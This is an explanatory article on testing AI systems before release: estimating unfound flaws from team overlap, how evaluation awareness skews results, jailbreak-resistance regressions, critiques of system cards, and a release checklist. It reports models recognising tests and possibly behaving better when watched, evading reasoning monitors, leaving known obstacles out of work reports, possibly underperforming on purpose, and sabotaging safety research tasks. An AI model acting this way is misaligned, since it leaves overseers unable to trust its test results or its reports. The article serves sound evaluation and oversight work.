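The rule of three is most useful for accidental harm, such as a bad answer to an innocent question, provided the test questions resemble real ones. For deliberate attacks, the skill and variety of the failed attempts matter more than their number.

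### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When testing does turn up flaws, the developer can use the overlap between staff and outsiders to estimate how many are left, as in the pre-release programme. If the staff find 40 flaws and the outsiders, working separately, find 30, with 12 on both lists, the same formula gives:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves 42 that nobody has found. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many fish in the next catch are marked.

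This estimate is rough even if the two teams worked independently. Because they found so few of the same flaws, a 95% range for the total runs from about 65 to 130. The estimate also depends on how well whoever compares the lists matches the flaws. If the teams described three of the shared flaws so differently that nobody matched them, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise to 133.

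Teams that think alike cause a worse error, because they find the same flaws and miss the same flaws. Here is an invented product with 275 flaws, most of them hard to find:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product | 75 | 200 | 275 |
| Found by the staff | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Found by the outsiders | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Found by both | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The totals in the last three rows are the same as before, so the formula again gives an estimate of 100 flaws, with 42 unfound, but 217 actually remain. Each team found at least a third of the easy flaws but under 3% of the hard ones, and the large overlap among the easy flaws made the search look far more complete than it was. Two teams that have read the same published jailbreaks and use the same attack software could easily get a similarly misleading estimate.

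Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If the staff test email and the outsiders test browsing, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high. The method works best when both teams test the same areas in different ways. A developer with money left could check the estimate by hiring a third team with a different background. If most of its findings are new, the estimate was too low.

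When neither team has found a universal jailbreak, the overlap formula divides zero by zero, so it can't show whether one exists, which was the most important question for Fable 5. The formula also counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. A developer might reasonably release a product with 42 unknown minor flaws, so the estimate should cover each level of severity separately where there are enough findings.

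### When the model recognises the test

Both calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as it will afterwards. That assumption has become doubtful for the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the models on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised tests as tests, than GPT-6 Astra had (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

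The rate was already high in the earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at high effort. Anthropic also found significant rates in the model behind Fable 5, and noted that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words.

To see how this weakens a result, take the worst case. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a fraction r of the situations it treats as real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, evaluators will measure

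measured rate = r × (1 − a)

A measured rate of 3% would then mean a true rate of 5% if the model recognises 40% of the tests, and 30% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises every test, the measured rate would be zero whatever the model does in real use.

Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because they don't know a. Counting the cases where the model mentions a test in its reasoning gives only a minimum for a. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, which makes that minimum less informative. Recognition probably isn't random either, since the most extreme scenarios tend to look the most artificial, so the results may be least reliable for the most serious dangers.

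On most of OpenAI's tests of behaviour, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, though they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests grow more misleading and the challenge grows harder. Under the formula, for example, if the measured rate stayed at 3% while recognition rose from 40% to 60%, the true rate would rise from 5% to 7.5%. This is still the worst case, because a model may recognise a test and behave just as it would anyway. Transformer also raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might be pretending to behave well in order to pass.

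Tests of ability have a similar weakness, since a model could deliberately do badly. GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on some of the biology tests, and Mowshowitz doesn't rule out that the model did this on purpose. A developer should check whether the model was trying before treating a low score as proof of safety.

A model's awareness that it is being tested casts doubt only on clean results, and it matters less for protections outside the model, such as code that limits which web addresses an agent may open. For the model's own behavior, developers should report results separately for samples with and without signs of awareness. If the model behaves worse in the samples without those signs, developers should base the release decision on those samples.

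### The weaker jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2

A clean result also goes out of date when the model changes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About two months later, it reported regressions in jailbreak resistance in the GPT-6.2 models and said it had adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

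The regression is more serious because OpenAI considers the two GPT-6.2 models its most capable releases for cybersecurity, and both meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in its safety framework. An attacker who jailbreaks one may therefore gain more than they would from jailbreaking any earlier OpenAI model.

A developer can make tricks succeed less often by having a model refuse more requests, without making the model any better at recognizing the tricks. Suppose a new version of the homework helper is more likely to write a pupil's essay when asked to play a teacher dictating one. The developer could make it refuse requests for sample paragraphs too, so that a pupil needs more steps to get an essay. Fewer tricks would succeed, but the helper would be no better at recognizing the role-play as a trick, and it would turn away pupils who had a good reason to ask for a sample.

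To judge such a repair, a reader needs the rates of successful jailbreaks and wrongful refusals, both before and after it. A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by applying the stricter boundary only to some accounts. OpenAI had already made GPT-6 Astra more conservative with accounts assessed as higher risk. This works better against people with a record of suspicious requests than against people with new accounts.

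Developers should test every new version with both plain and disguised requests, because a model can get worse at refusing one kind without getting worse at refusing the other. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse some requests that involved no jailbreak, and there is no evidence that these failures had the same cause as the regression.

### What to ask of a system card

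Most people outside a company can judge its testing only from the system card. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings, which concern the quality of the reporting, not the models.

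One complaint is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or its own methods, others on huge computing budgets or on settings that customers can't use. CAISS found similar limits in the cards from OpenAI and Google. It thought Anthropic did better than both at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination (test questions getting into a model's training data).

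CAISS was more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. In independent tests, the UK's AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic included this result in the card, but its summary leaves out the sevenfold increase and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The card is more than 500,000 characters long, so many readers will see only the summary. CAISS found comparable regressions in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and considers this an industry-wide problem.

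CAISS concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injections, while Anthropic reports performance broadly similar to its previous models and the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. They could both be right if results got worse on one test and improved on another, which is a reason to ask for each test's results separately.

CAISS also points to a decline in how the model handles conversations about self-harm. Anthropic does disclose this in its summary, and says that new instructions to the model in its Claude.ai app largely fixed the problem. A company that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get those instructions, so it should run its own tests for the problem.

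The CAISS analysis also objects to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without users' knowledge. This was probably the one that restricts help with developing leading AI models. By 11 June Anthropic had changed it so that requests go to an Opus model instead, and its apps notify the user when that happens. The card's change log records the revision, so people who read the card a week apart may have read about different safeguards.

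A reader should be able to find these things in a system card, preferably without leaving the summary for the worst of them:

- Every result that got worse since the last model, measured on the same test, and what the developer did about it.
- The version and safeguards behind each figure, and the product in which the testers used them. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, for example, Anthropic's apps pass it to an Opus model, while the programming interface returns a refusal by default.
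- Who attacked the system, for how long and with what access, including the attempts that failed.
- What each percentage is a share of, who or what judged success, and how often the judge was wrong.
- How often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and whether it behaved differently when it didn't.
- The outside testers' conclusions in their own words, with a note on whether any cuts affect them.
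- A dated list of changes to the card and to the safeguards it describes.

The public won't be able to reproduce some results, because publishing the attacks or the classifier's rules would help criminals. In those cases, the developer can let an outside evaluator rerun the test and publish whether the rerun supports the reported figure.

### A release checklist

A good system card describes the evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, including risks that red teaming doesn't measure. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low but not negligible with the model's protections in place. It also warns that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant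 chance of using the model's biological abilities without those protections, for instance by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Jailbreak testing would not reduce that danger.

Monitoring has to begin on launch day, because outsiders start looking for jailbreaks at once. At the end of June, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It would have been better to have all of this in place on 9 June.

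Developers also need to prepare for withdrawing a product. The export controls arrived on a Friday and took effect immediately, and Anthropic's only way to comply was to cut off everyone. A developer should have smaller steps ready, such as switching off one tool, sending one class of requests to an older model or limiting access to verified customers. Before launch, staff should rehearse each step and agree on what evidence would justify turning the product back on. Anthropic and the government had to work that out while customers waited. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

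Whoever decides on the release should have a written answer to each question below. If an answer is missing, the developer can delay the launch or limit it, for example by releasing to fewer users or leaving out the riskiest tool.

| | Question | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Did people and software that adapt their attacks test this exact build, with the safeguards customers will get? | The clean result comes from another build or from a fixed list of attacks |
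| Evidence | Has any result got worse since the last version? | Nobody has retested the repair or checked what it does to honest users |
| Evidence | Could the model have recognised the tests? | The case for release rests on good behaviour in scenarios that look artificial |
| Remaining risk | What is the worst thing an attacker could still do, and at what cost? | An open finding exceeds the limit set before testing |
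| Remaining risk | Which dangers did nobody test? | The list doesn't exist, or nobody has accepted responsibility for what is on it |
| Monitoring | Who will notice a new jailbreak, and how soon? | Reports go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends |
| Monitoring | How quickly can engineers add a safeguard and check it for false alarms? | They have never tried it on the finished product |
| Authority to withdraw | Who can restrict or switch off the product tonight? | The decision needs a meeting, or the person has no deputy |
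| Authority to withdraw | What evidence would bring it back? | The developer and its regulators have never discussed it |
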